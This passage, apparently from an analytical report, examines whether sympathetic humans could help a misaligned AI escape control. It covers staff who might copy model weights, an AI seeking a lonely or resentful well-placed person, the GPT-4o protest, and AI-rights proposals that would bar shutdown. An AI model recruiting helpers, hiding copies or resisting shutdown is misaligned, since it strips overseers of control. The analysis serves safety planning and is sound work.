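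But employees of AI companies differ from the general public. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, a minority of AI researchers must have thought it quite likely that AI already had subjective experience. Only 17% of the researchers agreed that developers should never build such AI, and 59% disagreed. Among the public, 41% agreed. People who think a conscious AI may exist and see nothing wrong with building one are more common among those who could copy it. Companies can reduce the danger by requiring two people to approve any transfer of a model. If the two were chosen at random and didn't know each other, the chance that both were willing to act for the AI would be less than one in a million, even in the high case.

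A few sympathisers with money or public office could also help an AI as much as many without. One rich sympathiser could pay for more computing power than thousands of ordinary ones. One legislator could delay a bill allowing the government to shut an AI down, although passing a law to protect it would take a majority. The AI could look for such people itself, and it wouldn't need to persuade an electorate if it could find one well-placed person who was lonely or angry with an employer.

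The August 2025 protest shows that a company may give way under little pressure. The English posts that Lai collected came from 381 accounts. Those accounts didn't reverse the decision by themselves, since many more people complained elsewhere and those who paid for ChatGPT had leverage as customers. But the protesters were still a tiny part of the user base, and OpenAI gave way in days. A company would presumably hold out longer if it believed that the model it was considering withdrawing was dangerous. However, it would have to be sure of the danger, and it would already know for certain that its customers were upset.

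### The 3.5% finding

Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, studied more than 300 campaigns since 1900 that tried to bring down a government or win independence for a territory, and found that none had failed when at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at their peak. Chenoweth has since identified exceptions in Brunei and Bahrain, and stresses that the figure describes past campaigns and is not a law. Most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached 3.5%.

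Chenoweth's 3.5% figure is based on people who took part in a movement, often at some risk. In the United States, 3.5% of the population is about 12 million people. More than twice that many adults, 29 million, support AI rights on the strictest wording. But that estimate comes from answers to a poll question, so it doesn't show that AI has the numbers for a successful movement. The high case above has 225,000 people willing to act, less than 0.1% of the population. The GPT-4o petition would have needed more than 500 times as many signatures to reach 12 million, and signing a petition is easier than marching.

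The finding applies poorly to AI rights for other reasons too. When 3.5% of a country demonstrates against a dictator, a much larger share usually agrees with them but stays at home. Chenoweth and the political scientist Maria Stephan explain the success of large nonviolent campaigns partly by defections, as soldiers and officials refuse to act against crowds that may include their own relatives. A movement for AI rights would start with 77% of voters wanting AI always to remain a tool under human control, including most of the officials it needed to win over.

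A misaligned AI also wouldn't necessarily need a movement. Bringing down a government takes a visible crowd, but hiding a copy of an AI works best if nobody notices. The 3.5% figure is somewhat useful for judging whether supporters could force a change in the law against everyone else's wishes, but not for judging covert help.

### Why millions of sympathisers might not be enough

Public support would help a misaligned AI only if it outweighed public opposition. On the June 2026 question, seven voters chose human control for every one who chose eventual rights. Opponents would also often have the easier task. For example, a company can switch off a model in minutes, while sympathisers would have to prevent that or have a copy ready.

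Sympathy for one AI doesn't easily transfer to another. Many of the users who mourned GPT-4o were openly hostile to GPT-5, which came from the same company and did the same job. Some complained that it was cold or ignored their feelings. Lai also found few posts from people planning to move to a different service, because they saw their companion as inseparable from the model. One user wrote that without GPT-4o, the companion he called Rui wasn't Rui. So any particular AI could call on only some of the people who are attached to an AI. If ten million people were divided equally among a hundred chatbots, each person devoted to one, a misaligned chatbot would have 100,000 supporters, and the other 9.9 million people might well see it as a rival or a threat.

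Blame seems to spread from one AI to others more than affection does. In the experiments by Manoli and colleagues, one AI's sabotage lowered people's concern for all AIs. If affection stays with a single model while distrust spreads to every model, the number of sympathisers could fall quickly after a serious incident. The comparison isn't exact, since the experiments didn't test whether one AI's good deeds improve people's views of the others.

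Many sympathisers are also afraid of AI, and most people in Dreksler's survey wanted an AI with subjective experience to be held accountable for its actions. Someone who feels both sympathy and fear would want the same for a dangerous AI, much as people who oppose cruelty to prisoners still want prisons. A misaligned AI would have to persuade that person that it wasn't dangerous, which is harder than persuading them that it has feelings.

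### Supporters of AI welfare who would hold AI back

People who care about AI welfare might also make a misaligned AI less likely. Fernandez and colleagues, for example, worry that AI suffering could exceed the suffering of animals in farming and research, and their main recommendation is to avoid research that aims to create conscious AI. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has argued for a ban for similar reasons. Developers who followed this advice would not build a sentient AI that people might then want to rescue.

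The polls don't show how common this combination is. In 2023, 37.7% of AIMS respondents with an opinion supported legal rights for sentient AIs, and 61.5% supported a ban on developing sentience in AI. By the same bounds as before, anywhere from none to all of the rights supporters could also want the ban. The link between caution and lower concern in the 2021 AIMS round is some evidence against a large overlap. Analyzing the open AIMS data would settle this too.

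Opposing the creation of sentient AI doesn't determine what someone would do once it exists. A person who thinks it should never have been made may be especially upset at the idea of deleting it. But developers can address that worry without letting the AI act. *Save GPT-4o* cites Anthropic's commitment, made in late 2025, to preserve the weights of its models and interview them before retirement. A stored model can't pursue any goals, and a sympathiser who knows it still exists and could be run again has less reason to steal it.

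Other people support AI rights to prevent a conflict between humans and AIs. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, make the best-known case in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one many countries give to animals, would do little to weaken each side's reason to strike first. They think the basic economic rights that companies already have, to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, would weaken it. Humans and AIs could then trade in small ways over a long time, and each side would lose something by attacking the other.

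Suppose, for example, that trade with humans is worth 3 units a year to an AI, and that seizing everything would bring it 30 units once and end the trade. Peace is worth more if the AI expects trade to continue for more than ten years. If humans become less useful and trade falls to 1 unit a year, it would need to expect more than thirty years of trade. If it can also seize whatever produces those units, no number of years is enough. The argument for peace through trade is therefore strongest for AIs that are roughly as capable as humans, and it weakens as they become more capable. *Against Coercion* (2026) considers why even a superintelligent AI would stay loyal after getting its rights, and answers partly that the contract would protect AIs from each other as well as from humans. That gives an AI a reason to want some legal order, but not necessarily one that includes humans.

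The public mostly supports the rights that Salib and Goldstein think would do little for safety. In the study by Lima and colleagues, people favoured protecting machines from cruelty but tended to oppose letting them enter contracts. Poll support for "AI rights" is therefore weak evidence of support for Salib and Goldstein's plan. A law against cruelty might satisfy most sympathisers without making conflict between humans and AIs any less dangerous.

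Supporters of AI rights also disagree about the off-switch, which matters most for a misaligned AI. *Against Coercion* would give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights and the computing power it needs to exist. Taken literally, that would stop a developer from shutting it down or retraining it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that rights need not outlaw shutdown, and that an off-switch could work at least as safely in a system with AI rights as in one that treats AIs as objects. It draws on how courts already resolve conflicts between human rights. The police can arrest a person who has rights if they follow a fair procedure, and something similar could apply to an AI that shows signs of becoming dangerous.

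People who accept that version of AI rights would be poor recruits for an AI that had broken the rules. They might demand a hearing before anyone switched it off, and a hearing could take more time than humans have if the AI is fast and capable. But if the hearing went against the AI, they would have no reason to help it escape.
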